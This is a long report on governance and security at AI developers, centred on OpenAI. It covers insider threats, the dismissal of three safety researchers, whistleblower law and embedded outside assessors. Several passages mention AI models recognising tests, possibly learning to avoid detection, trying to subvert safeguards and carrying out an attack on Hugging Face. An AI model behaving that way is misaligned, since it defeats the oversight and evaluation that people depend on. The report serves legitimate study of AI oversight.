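A later case at OpenAI is still before the courts. On 30 September 2026, staff found an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer, on 9 October. He was not authorised to attend meetings there, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026).

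Prosecutors say they have since found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's computer, including dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings and conversations from September. They also say he was often in touch with people linked to the Saudi government. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to the eavesdropping charge and denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). His lawyers portray him as an over-curious tinkerer, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which cites the Financial Times.

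OpenAI found the recorder about two days after someone installed it, during what Antena 3 calls a routine check, but if the prosecutors are right, the recordings had already gone on for weeks. The Tribune's *Saudi National OpenAI engineer arrested for installing covert audio device* reports that the arrested engineer had also searched OpenAI's systems for executives' calendars and meeting rooms. Those searches could have been a warning, but an engineer may have many innocent reasons to look up a meeting.

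Neither case involves the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that largely determine what it can do. Anyone with the weights and enough computers could run the model. But in 2024 the French developer Mistral said that an employee of one of its customers had leaked the weights of an older model. Controls also need to cover outside organisations with authorised access, which could include the assessors a developer invites in.

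### How developers protect their models

OpenAI's governance framework says that access to unreleased weights may require approval from more than one person, and that the company encrypts the weights and logs access to them. OpenAI also screens employees and contractors, trains them and monitors its systems for unusual activity.

These are the right kinds of control, but the framework doesn't disclose how many people can access the weights, how many requests the approvers refuse, or whether an approver is allowed to work for the person making the request. An approver who sees 50 honest requests a week may stop reading them, much as the guards at Y-12 stopped checking their alarms.

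In May 2025 Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls for its most capable models, including two-person approval for access to model weights and limits on how much data can leave its systems. That month it also changed its safety framework so that its security standard did not have to stop sophisticated insiders, such as employees with lasting access to the systems that handle the weights. Anthropic was candid about this exclusion, and such insiders are very hard to stop, but they are also best placed to steal a model.

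AI agents with access like an employee's now count as insiders too. OpenAI lists isolated environments for running models among its protections against insider threats.

A 2024 report from RAND, an American research organisation, recommended keeping model weights on a small number of closely controlled systems, reducing the number of people with access, and setting up a programme to detect insider threats. Reducing access is probably the best first step, because it doesn't require anyone to judge character. If 300 people can copy a model and only 20 need to, revoking the other 280 people's access protects the model more than investigating all 300.

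### Vetting and who may serve

Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI's Superalignment team, wrote in 2024 that developers would eventually need security clearances, constant monitoring of staff and strict limits on what each person knows. *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats*, which draws on 35 years of research, much of it at an American defence centre, argues against relying only on technology and stresses human factors. A colleague may know that someone who copied a file at midnight has just lost a promotion, which monitoring would not show.

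Even a very good vetting check can flag mostly innocent people when few employees would steal. Suppose Larkfield has 4,000 employees, of whom four would steal, and its check catches three of the four and wrongly flags 2% of the honest staff. About 80 of the 83 people flagged would be innocent. Larkfield might reasonably ask all 83 a few more questions, but it would be wrong to dismiss them.

Requiring government clearances would exclude many more people, because normally only American citizens can hold one. MacroPolo, a research group that tracked AI talent, found that in 2022 about 38% of the leading AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had earned it in the United States. Some have since become citizens, but a strict clearance requirement would still exclude a large part of the field.

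A citizenship rule would have kept out Ding and Alfozan, who were both permanent residents, but not Aldrich Ames or Robert Hanssen, American citizens who spied for Moscow from inside the CIA and the FBI. Both held high clearances, and Ames passed lie detector tests. The rule might also leave a safety team with fewer people who can read Chinese research or who understand how foreign governments use AI.

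American biologists considered the same trade-off after the anthrax letters. In 2009 a federal biosecurity advisory board advised against a national reliability programme for everyone who works with the most dangerous germs. It found little evidence that such programmes identify people who will do harm, and feared that they would drive scientists out of the field. The board preferred to strengthen existing checks and encourage laboratory staff to report concerns about colleagues.

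Clearances also shift power over a safety team to whoever grants them. If a reviewer can't work without a clearance, withdrawing it has much the same effect as firing her. Following a 1988 Supreme Court decision, American courts rarely question the reasons for withdrawing a clearance. A government that disliked a reviewer's findings could remove her that way even if the company wanted to keep her.

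Vetting people according to their tasks would exclude fewer of them than vetting the whole team to one standard. Someone who tests whether a model can help with biological weapons may need a thorough check, but someone who reviews whether the company followed its own rules probably does not. The reviewer could still question the tester's methods without seeing the model's most dangerous answers.

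### Who watches the security and safety teams

Hanssen worked in counterintelligence, the part of the FBI that hunts spies. He searched the FBI's database for his name to see whether anyone suspected him, and avoided jobs that required a lie detector test. Bunn and Sagan conclude that the people who know most about an organisation's defences need especially close monitoring, which they call "guarding the guardians".

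Security staff at an AI developer should not be able to edit the logs of their own activity. Internal audit could keep a copy of the logs. The auditors would then hold sensitive records too, but they would not need access to the models, so no one team could both take a model and erase the evidence.

Larkfield could divide four sensitive powers in this way:

| Action | Who must agree | Who checks afterwards |
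|---|---|---|
| Copy a model's weights | Two people with different managers | Internal audit examines a random sample. |
| Test a model without its safeguards | The evaluator and a colleague from another team | Security staff review the record of the session. |
| Read an employee's messages | The head of security and a lawyer with no part in any dispute with her | A board committee sees every case that involves safety staff. |
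| Suspend a safety reviewer's access | The head of security alone in an emergency, for up to three days | The same committee decides whether to extend the suspension. |

A search of messages needs an agreed purpose as well as two approvals. If the head of security writes down what she is looking for before she starts, she can't easily turn a search for stolen files into a search for complaints about the chief executive. She should still be free to act on evidence of a serious crime that she finds by chance.

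Security staff need to be able to cut off a reviewer's access quickly, because a thief could copy a model in hours. The committee should find out what the reviewer was working on, and someone who doesn't report to the research division should finish it. The directors would then learn that a model had failed its safety test even if the reviewer who was about to report it never came back.

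## What happens to safety staff who object or talk to outsiders?

In September 2026 OpenAI's security staff asked three safety researchers to unlock their personal phones, and on 1 October the company dismissed all three. Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni say they did nothing wrong and suspect that OpenAI wanted to get rid of them because of their safety work. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. Neither side has published enough evidence to settle the dispute.

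### What the three were working on

Korbak and Balesni wanted to preserve researchers' ability to catch misbehaving models by reading their "chain of thought", the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Researchers can use it to see what a model plans to do, but newer designs may let models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

In summer 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs, The Wall Street Journal reports. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI discussion channel whose members included the company's chief scientist. By August Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, had permission to talk to Greenblatt about it, and sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

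Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the records. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's head of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. Korbak says he argued internally that METR would not get enough access. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the investigators got six days. Korbak says he exchanged messages with Greenblatt on OpenAI's internal system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

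Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use. She also coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety research can keep up. Korbak and colleagues say 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition calling for pacing.

### The leak inquiry and the dismissals

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI's chief scientist called the report "confused". Within weeks the company began looking for the source of the leak.

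Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. They found that the chats on some of the phones were set to delete messages after a fixed time. About a week later, OpenAI called the three researchers to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them.

Korbak and Balesni say OpenAI gave them different explanations. Korbak wrote that OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR but gave no details and put nothing in writing, according to The Indian Express (2026). Balesni wrote that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", as quoted in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. He took this to imply that he had leaked company secrets, which he denies.

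Wang says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. The company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and she says she had asked IT to remove that access almost a year earlier. In her account, reported by Financial Express, the executive's messages appeared among her own on her phone, and she opened a sensitive one by mistake and told the executive within minutes.

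All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI, and Greenblatt denies being The Information's source.

### The letter and OpenAI's reply

On 8 October the researchers published their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies. They wanted OpenAI to stop developing models in ways that make them harder to monitor, write clear rules on how employees may work with safety organisations, and keep its promise to bring in outside assessors. They did not ask for their jobs back. They also mentioned a rumour that they had shared a memo meant for the board, and wrote that OpenAI had never raised it with them.

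OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day that the investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a serious breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They also agreed with the letter that the whole industry needed to keep its models monitorable.

OpenAI has since told NPR, in a report carried by KJZZ, that each of the three researchers had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with outside evaluators. It later referred to a "pattern of misconduct", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. A spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

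The spokeswoman also said OpenAI had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox itself. That makes the case against Wang harder to follow, because Wang says the reason OpenAI gave her was repeated access. The company might object to what she read or what she did with it, but it has not said so publicly.

OpenAI may have good reasons to say so little. Employers usually keep dismissals private, and a full explanation might reveal the secret the company was trying to protect. But a company with a weak case could give the same reasons, so OpenAI's silence supports neither account.

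### Weighing the two accounts

Much of what happened is undisputed. The disagreement is mostly about what the researchers shared and what OpenAI's rules allowed at the time.

| Subject | Not in dispute | In dispute | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Talking to METR was part of his job. | Whether he told outsiders more than the rules allowed | The written rules that applied that summer, and any surviving messages |
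| Balesni | He worked on limits for designs that hide a model's reasoning. | Whether OpenAI had approved everything he shared | The approvals, and the version he sent to Greenblatt |
| Wang | OpenAI had given her access to an executive's inbox. | Whether she misused it | The email log and her requests to the IT department |
| The leak | The Information published details about Astra. | Who supplied them | Records of who knew those details and whom they told |

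OpenAI kept employing Korbak after he posted that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and glad to be allowed to say so. It also kept employing Balesni after he posted that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. No report suggests that OpenAI punished the hundreds of others who signed the petition. This gives OpenAI's account some support, because it makes it less likely that the company dismissed the researchers simply for their opinions.

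But executives could tolerate a critical post and still resent an employee who gave outsiders the means to check the company's claims. Korbak and colleagues write that OpenAI was drawing up rules for the Hugging Face investigation during the investigation itself. If so, an employee could have broken a rule that nobody had explained to him. OpenAI says that its policies were clear and that it forgives good-faith mistakes.

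The disappearing messages are ambiguous too. Someone leaking secrets would want to delete the evidence, but Korbak says security-conscious people in Silicon Valley use the setting routinely. The deleted messages might have cleared him. It would help to know whether OpenAI investigated other employees who used Signal with outsiders.

The investigators' original report could be the best evidence. OpenAI's case would be strong if the report listed particular documents and recipients before executives decided what to do, and weak if it contained little more than the use of Signal. The Safety and Security Committee could require executives to hand it over, but the committee does not seem to have replied publicly to the letter by early December.

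### Congress and California

On 29 October, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they asked what the three had shared, with whom, why it justified dismissal, and whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They wanted answers by 13 November, but OpenAI does not seem to have published any.

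The lawmakers' letter also says, citing The New York Times, that two employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that models could ship on time. If this is right, incompetence does not fully explain the failure in July, because the two employees had noticed the danger but lacked the authority to make the company act.

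California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the attack. He blamed "an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The introduction to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of frustrating the state's investigation by supplying mostly public material and redacted messages, but it does not mention the dismissals.

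An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had worked constructively with Bonta's office and that the suit singled out OpenAI for a problem every major developer has found, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations. If the case goes ahead, the state's lawyers may obtain records of what employees told executives before July.

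*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion article by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (Koch 2026), argues that OpenAI polices its safety staff more strictly than its own conduct. It points out that OpenAI dismissed the researchers two days after signing an accord that commits it to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The timing is weak evidence, because the leak inquiry began before OpenAI signed the accord. All three writers help AI whistleblowers, so they know the subject well but are not neutral.

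### Earlier dismissals and resignations

In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, two researchers who had spent time on the Superalignment team, over alleged leaks. Early reports did not make clear what either had allegedly leaked, according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*.

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that Aschenbrenner later said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He believes he was actually fired for taking concerns about the company's security to the board. OpenAI denied this. Izmailov has said much less in public, so his case provides little evidence for either account.

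In both the 2024 and 2026 cases, safety researchers shared something with outsiders and disagreed with OpenAI about whether it was confidential. But Aschenbrenner says that in 2024 the company told him exactly what he had done wrong. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, notes that this explanation made OpenAI look worse and suggests that this may have influenced how it handled the 2026 dismissals. If so, public criticism of the 2024 explanation gave OpenAI a reason to explain less in 2026.

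In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees had to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed. Chief executive Sam Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, and the company released most former employees from the promise.

The following month, current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter asking AI companies to let staff raise concerns internally and publicly without retaliation, according to The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024). In July, whistleblowers said they had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's severance and nondisclosure terms were illegal. Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI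 to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024) reports that Senator Chuck Grassley took up the issue.

Other senators asked whether OpenAI itself had the strict rules against retaliation and the whistleblower channel that it required of its suppliers (Office of Senator Schatz, *Letter to OpenAI*).

An employee who resigns is freer to choose what to say and when, but gives up any influence inside the company. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned publicly in September 2026, days after METR reported on the Hugging Face attack. He warned that some AI researchers thought their products had a meaningful chance of wiping out humanity. The Wall Street Journal reports that after he left, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the idea of pacing AI research.

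Coxon's resignation got far more attention than an internal memo would have. But a general warning from someone who has resigned is a poor substitute for a specific one from an employee who can still see the test results. A second or third resignation would probably attract less notice.

### How one dismissal can silence many

An employee who reports a danger takes a personal risk for a benefit that goes mostly to other people. Suppose an evaluator at Larkfield would lose $1 million in shares if the company dismissed her, and she puts the risk of dismissal for talking to an outside assessor at 1 in 10,000. Her expected loss is $100, so she talks to the assessor. Larkfield then dismisses a colleague after a similar conversation and gives no clear reason. If she now puts the risk at 1 in 100, her expected loss is $10,000, and she may leave it to someone else to talk to the assessor.

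Larkfield's unexplained dismissal of her colleague can frighten her even if Larkfield had an excellent reason, because she responds to what she knows. If Larkfield announced that it had dismissed him for sending a model's design to a competitor, she would have no reason to change her estimate.

Vague rules make the problem worse. For example, Larkfield might rate conversations with outsiders from 0 (harmless) to 10 (extremely sensitive) and want to forbid anything above 8. If it writes that limit down, a careful employee can have any conversation rated up to 8. If it doesn't, she may think the limit could be anywhere from 3 to 8 and stop at 3. Larkfield then loses most of the conversations it meant to allow, including many that would help the assessors.

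A vague rule also gives managers more power over critics. They can tolerate a conversation while it is useful and call it a breach later. If many employees stop talking to outsiders, those who continue stand out and may seem more suspicious.

How much fear reduces the board's chance of hearing about a problem depends on how many people know about it. Suppose five employees notice a faulty test, and each independently has a 50% chance of reporting it. There is then a 97% chance that at least one does. If fear lowers each person's chance to 10%, the chance of at least one report falls to 41%. If only one person knows, it falls from 50% to 10%. Secrecy about a model's design tends to leave only one person aware of a problem.

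Evidence that the dismissals have silenced people at OpenAI is still thin. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns, but he has an interest in the dispute. Mowshowitz observes that current employees have not commented. They may be afraid or just avoiding an employment dispute they know little about.

OpenAI could reduce any fear by publishing rules on contact with outsiders, as the three asked. Anthropic has come closer to this. In October it told employees to share information with METR's assessors except in listed categories, such as the design of its models. Such a rule leaves employees with less to guess about. Boise State Public Radio reports that one group of assessors at OpenAI must involve the company before having a substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance.

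### Retaliation and hotlines at other companies

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of the frauds, more than either auditors or the Securities and Exchange Commission did. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said their employers had fired them, forced them to quit or significantly changed their duties.

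The 82% figure comes from the employees' own accounts, and it probably overstates the risk for someone who raises a concern internally. Suppose 100 employees each report a problem, and managers quietly fix 90 of the problems without punishing anyone. The other ten employees go public, and eight of them face retaliation. Researchers who studied only the public cases would find a retaliation rate of 80%, although the rate among all employees who spoke up was 8%.

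Dyck, Morse and Zingales also found that financial rewards mattered. People who expose fraud against the American government can sometimes claim part of the money it recovers. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where such claims were common, and 14% in industries where they were unavailable. A safety researcher who warns about a dangerous model usually has no similar reward to offset the shares she could lose.

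A hotline lets employees report problems without first going public. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), studied records from a company that runs hotlines for more than 1,000 American companies and found that companies whose employees used the hotlines more later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less in fines and settlements. When use was one standard deviation higher, companies had about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and paid about 20% less in settlements over three years.

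The reports may have let managers fix problems early. But employees are also more likely to use a hotline if they trust their managers, and trustworthy managers may get into less trouble anyway. Still, the results suggest that directors should not take few hotline reports as good news. OpenAI's directors could compare how many concerns the safety teams raised before and after October 2026. A sharp fall would support the researchers' warning about fear, unless the company had fixed much of what staff used to complain about.

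### Which disclosures the law protects

Most whistleblower laws protect people only if they report to certain recipients. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, wrote that California law protects employees who go to the government or report internally, but not those who go to private organisations or the press. Nolan, who quotes him, concludes that the three researchers probably would not qualify for protection.

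California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, has the same limit. It protects employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a dangerous loss of control over a model. They may report that their company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

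| Law | Who has protection | Whom they may tell | Does it cover private messages to METR? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's act | Employees who assess or manage the gravest risks | The attorney general, federal authorities, their managers, and colleagues with similar duties who can investigate | No |
| EU whistleblower directive | Employees, contractors and former staff | The company, public authorities and, in some cases, the public | Probably not |
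| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill | Employees and contractors | Federal authorities, Congress and their managers | No |

All three researchers probably held jobs that qualify for protection. Their messages to Greenblatt would not be protected, but their objections to their own managers might be. If they could show that those objections contributed to the dismissals, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the researchers anyway. To meet that demanding standard, the company would need to reveal much more than it has so far.

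The researchers would first have to show that they had reported a specific danger. A warning that the industry is losing its ability to monitor models might be too general, and one that a capable model was running without any monitoring would fit better. However, the attack on Hugging Face did not cause harm on the scale the act describes.

An employee who took the same concern to Bonta's office would have been better protected than one who took it to METR. Bullock thinks the law probably should not protect disclosures to outside safety groups. Private organisations can leak, and they may have ties to a competitor. But METR may understand the evidence better than a government lawyer, and OpenAI had already invited it in. A law could partly solve this by protecting employees who give relevant information to an assessor their company has approved.

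California's act also requires large developers to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. The company must give the person who made a report monthly updates, and must share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If the two employees who warned OpenAI's executives about poor monitoring had used such a channel, the directors might have heard about the problem before July.

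Anonymity protects staff less in a small team. If only six people know about a test, an anonymous report about it has only six likely authors, and a manager may recognise an argument that one of them has been making for months. If security staff then ask all six to unlock their phones, the search may reveal the author even if it was for something else.

The European Union's whistleblower directive covers more people, and since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. An employee can report directly to the authorities, including through a confidential channel at the European Commission's AI Office. She may also go public if the authorities fail to act in time or if the danger is imminent. A private message to METR would not be a report to an authority, and it probably would not be a public disclosure either. The directive would also be of little use to an OpenAI employee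 in San Francisco, although it could protect a colleague at the company's Irish subsidiary.

Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect reports of serious dangers and security weaknesses even when no law was broken, and would stop companies from making employees sign away these protections. It does not seem to have become law by late 2026.

Congress could also weaken the existing protection. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin says Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill that would cancel most of the main AI laws in California, Illinois and New York. He says it would stop states from requiring developers to publish safety plans or report incidents. Even if California's rule against retaliation survived, it would no longer protect employees who reported breaches of duties the bill had abolished.

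## Can laws and outside assessors make up for weak independence inside?

A whistleblower law helps an employee once she has spotted a danger and decided to speak. Lawmakers can also act earlier, by telling developers how to organise their safety work or by having outsiders check it. Most rules that governments had adopted by late 2026 require developers to make someone responsible for safety, but few protect that person's freedom to disagree with the chief executive.

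### What the rules require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes internal organisation in the most detail. Its safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, has signatories assign four responsibilities. A board committee or similar body oversees the most serious risks, and managers are responsible for the risks their own work creates. A senior executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors the whole process. A head of audit or someone in a similar role tells the board whether the process works.

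The code's one firm rule on independence is that the executive who monitors the process may not also be responsible for activities that create the risk, such as research and product development. Mia Glaese, who oversees both research and safety at OpenAI, could not fill this role, although OpenAI could comply by appointing someone else. The code also requires enough staff, money, information and computing power for the work. But it does not restrict who may dismiss the monitoring executive, so a chief executive can still replace an executive who objects too often.

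Signatories also normally have to bring in independent outside evaluators. They may skip this if a model is about as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they search for qualified evaluators and find none. The second exception could become important because few organisations do this work.

Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to show they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine companies for breaching those duties.

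California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act takes a lighter approach, requiring large developers to publish a safety framework that describes their internal governance and use of outside assessors. They must then follow it or risk a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A company could therefore comply by publishing an accurate description of a weak safety unit. The act still gives the compliance function some influence, because lawyers can tell executives that ignoring the published rules would be illegal. An earlier draft would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

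New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's approach. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. Unlike a published framework, an outside auditor can test whether a safety unit's account is true, though much will depend on who chooses the auditor.

President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to Forbes' *White House releases 'Accord' between billionaire AI execs*. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* reports that nobody can enforce the accord in court.

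| Rule | What a company must have | What supports independence | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Named people to oversee, monitor and audit risk management | The executive who monitors risk can't run research or products, and the audit results go to the board. | Voluntary, but tied to binding duties |
| California's act | A published framework that covers internal governance | Protection for whistleblowers, but no rule on who controls the safety staff | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
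| New York's RAISE Act | A similar framework | No rule on who controls the safety staff | Binding from January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | An annual audit from 2028 | The auditor must be independent. | Binding |
| White House accord | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | The auditor comes from outside. | None |

Requiring a developer to have a unit can achieve very little by itself. OpenAI's original safety committee included the chief executive, yet it would have matched the accord's description as well as the more independent committee the company has now.

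### Why outsiders want to work inside

Outside researchers have tested OpenAI's models before release since GPT-4. They usually had access to a model for a limited time and saw little of how the company trained or monitored it.

This kind of test becomes less informative as models get better at recognising it. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a case in which the group declined to give a formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 because the model recognised tests so often that its good behaviour in them proved little.

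In June, after assessing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) said it might become more worried if a later model misbehaved much less, because that model could have learned to avoid detection. Tests before release can't rule this out. An assessor would need to look at the company's internal systems to see how the model behaved during training and whether the monitoring would have caught misbehavior.

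METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI as an outside assessor from 21 July to 11 August 2026. The researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. According to the Singaporean news outlet CNA, OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and they worked on company devices that never left the building.

The two researchers found several weaknesses in how OpenAI monitored its agents. OpenAI says it has fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this. The researchers examined the monitoring as it stood on or before 21 July, when OpenAI was already expanding it.

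Two outsiders found these faults in three weeks, so embedding assessors can be worth the trouble. The published summary doesn't show whether OpenAI's own staff missed the faults or found them but lacked the authority to get them fixed. An assessor could help answer this by asking to see earlier internal reports.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The researchers could not independently disclose what it had removed. METR and Redwood said they expected future assessments to be more open.

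The outsiders who investigated the attack on Hugging Face had only six days on site. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much to read that they relied heavily on AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than a person's. Ryan Greenblatt, who took part, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong or overconfident. More time would have improved the inquiry even without more access.

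### The agreements of November 2026

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research and METR look for dangerous behaviour in AI models. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, will examine OpenAI's own tests. Goodfire studies the calculations inside models to explain their behaviour.

| Assessor | Time | Access | Contact with staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
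| METR and Redwood, summer pilot | Three weeks | Internal code and documentation | Some technical staff | A broad summary, which OpenAI could redact without the assessors disclosing it |
| Apollo Research | Four months, six people | Selected models, training records, test results and monitoring | People OpenAI has approved; Apollo may suggest others | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, and Apollo may explain the effect |
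| Goodfire | Not specified | Internal models and systems | Works with OpenAI's researchers | Will publish some findings, but mainly serves OpenAI's researchers |
| METR, first phase | Not specified | Saved versions and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not specified | Not specified |
| Transluce | Six weeks | Selected models, internal tests, transcripts and safety documents | Researchers who can provide context | One report; OpenAI may redact non-public information, and Transluce may say if this affected its conclusions |

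Transluce's job is the closest to internal audit. It will examine whether OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and attempts to cheat. If the tests are poor, the Safety Advisory Group and the board could receive honestly reported results and still misjudge the danger.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also describes the strongest route to the board. Transluce can take a dispute over access or redactions directly to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive the complete report. Directors could then compare an outsider's findings with what the executives have told them. Transluce will also publish which requests for more access OpenAI refused.

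The public will learn less than the directors do. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A finding about a model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack would therefore reach the committee but not OpenAI's customers or others on the internet.

Apollo will investigate whether models try to subvert the safeguards meant to control them or their successors. It will look at whether training rewards this, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when employees use the models, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold anything just because it looks bad.

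Apollo may find that promise hard to check. If OpenAI refuses to provide a training record on security grounds, Apollo can report the refusal but can't tell whether the record was embarrassing as well as sensitive. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits publicly as essential. With that explanation, readers can at least learn which conclusions rest on incomplete evidence.

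METR can set its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI has selected. It had proposed a much broader survey, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed work was narrower. They have also provisionally agreed on another study of monitoring but have not settled its scope.

### Less access than an employee has

On 12 September, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", but the November agreements fall short of that. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's, and none of the four organisations can read the company's internal messages.

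Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees. She thinks these conversations matter because employees "tell you what you're missing", as Boise State Public Radio quotes her. An outsider who asks for the results of one test may get an honest and complete answer but never hear about a more worrying test they didn't know to ask about.

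The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October also see the agreements as a retreat. Mikita Balesni wrote that in his last week at the company he heard outside assessors bargaining over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why they were negotiating at all when Altman had already made a public commitment, and "nobody had a good answer". Balesni has a dispute with the company, but his description fits the terms the assessors later published.

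Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements as useful work that no law required OpenAI to do. He also pointed out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. That is probably the most serious gap for anyone worried about weak independence. For example, Apollo could find that a model tries to evade monitoring without learning whether a manager had ignored a warning about it.

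OpenAI has some good arguments in its defense. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the company was giving them deep access to the tools and models most relevant to its safety claims. A spokesperson told NPR that the field had no standards for such assessments and that OpenAI expected to deepen its relationships with assessors. The spokesperson added that assessors could ask to speak to employees who were not yet on the approved list.

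CNA reports that companies also fear assessors will carry secrets to competitors. The fear is reasonable when the same few organisations assess several rivals. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for disclosing conflicts of interest and for cooling-off periods. These should reduce the risk, but researchers will still remember what they learned when they move to their next assignment.

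Employee-like access might also be the wrong goal if people take it literally. METR itself proposed in October that assessors get access comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions, which is less than unrestricted access. Assessors also need some rights that employees lack. An OpenAI researcher who published an unwelcome finding without permission could lose her job, whereas Apollo's contract lets it publish its conclusions.

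OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). It could reasonably ask for a few weeks to fix a security flaw, because a criminal could use the report to exploit the flaw in the meantime. A delay makes much less sense for a finding that executives overruled their safety staff, though OpenAI could reasonably ask for a few days to check the facts.

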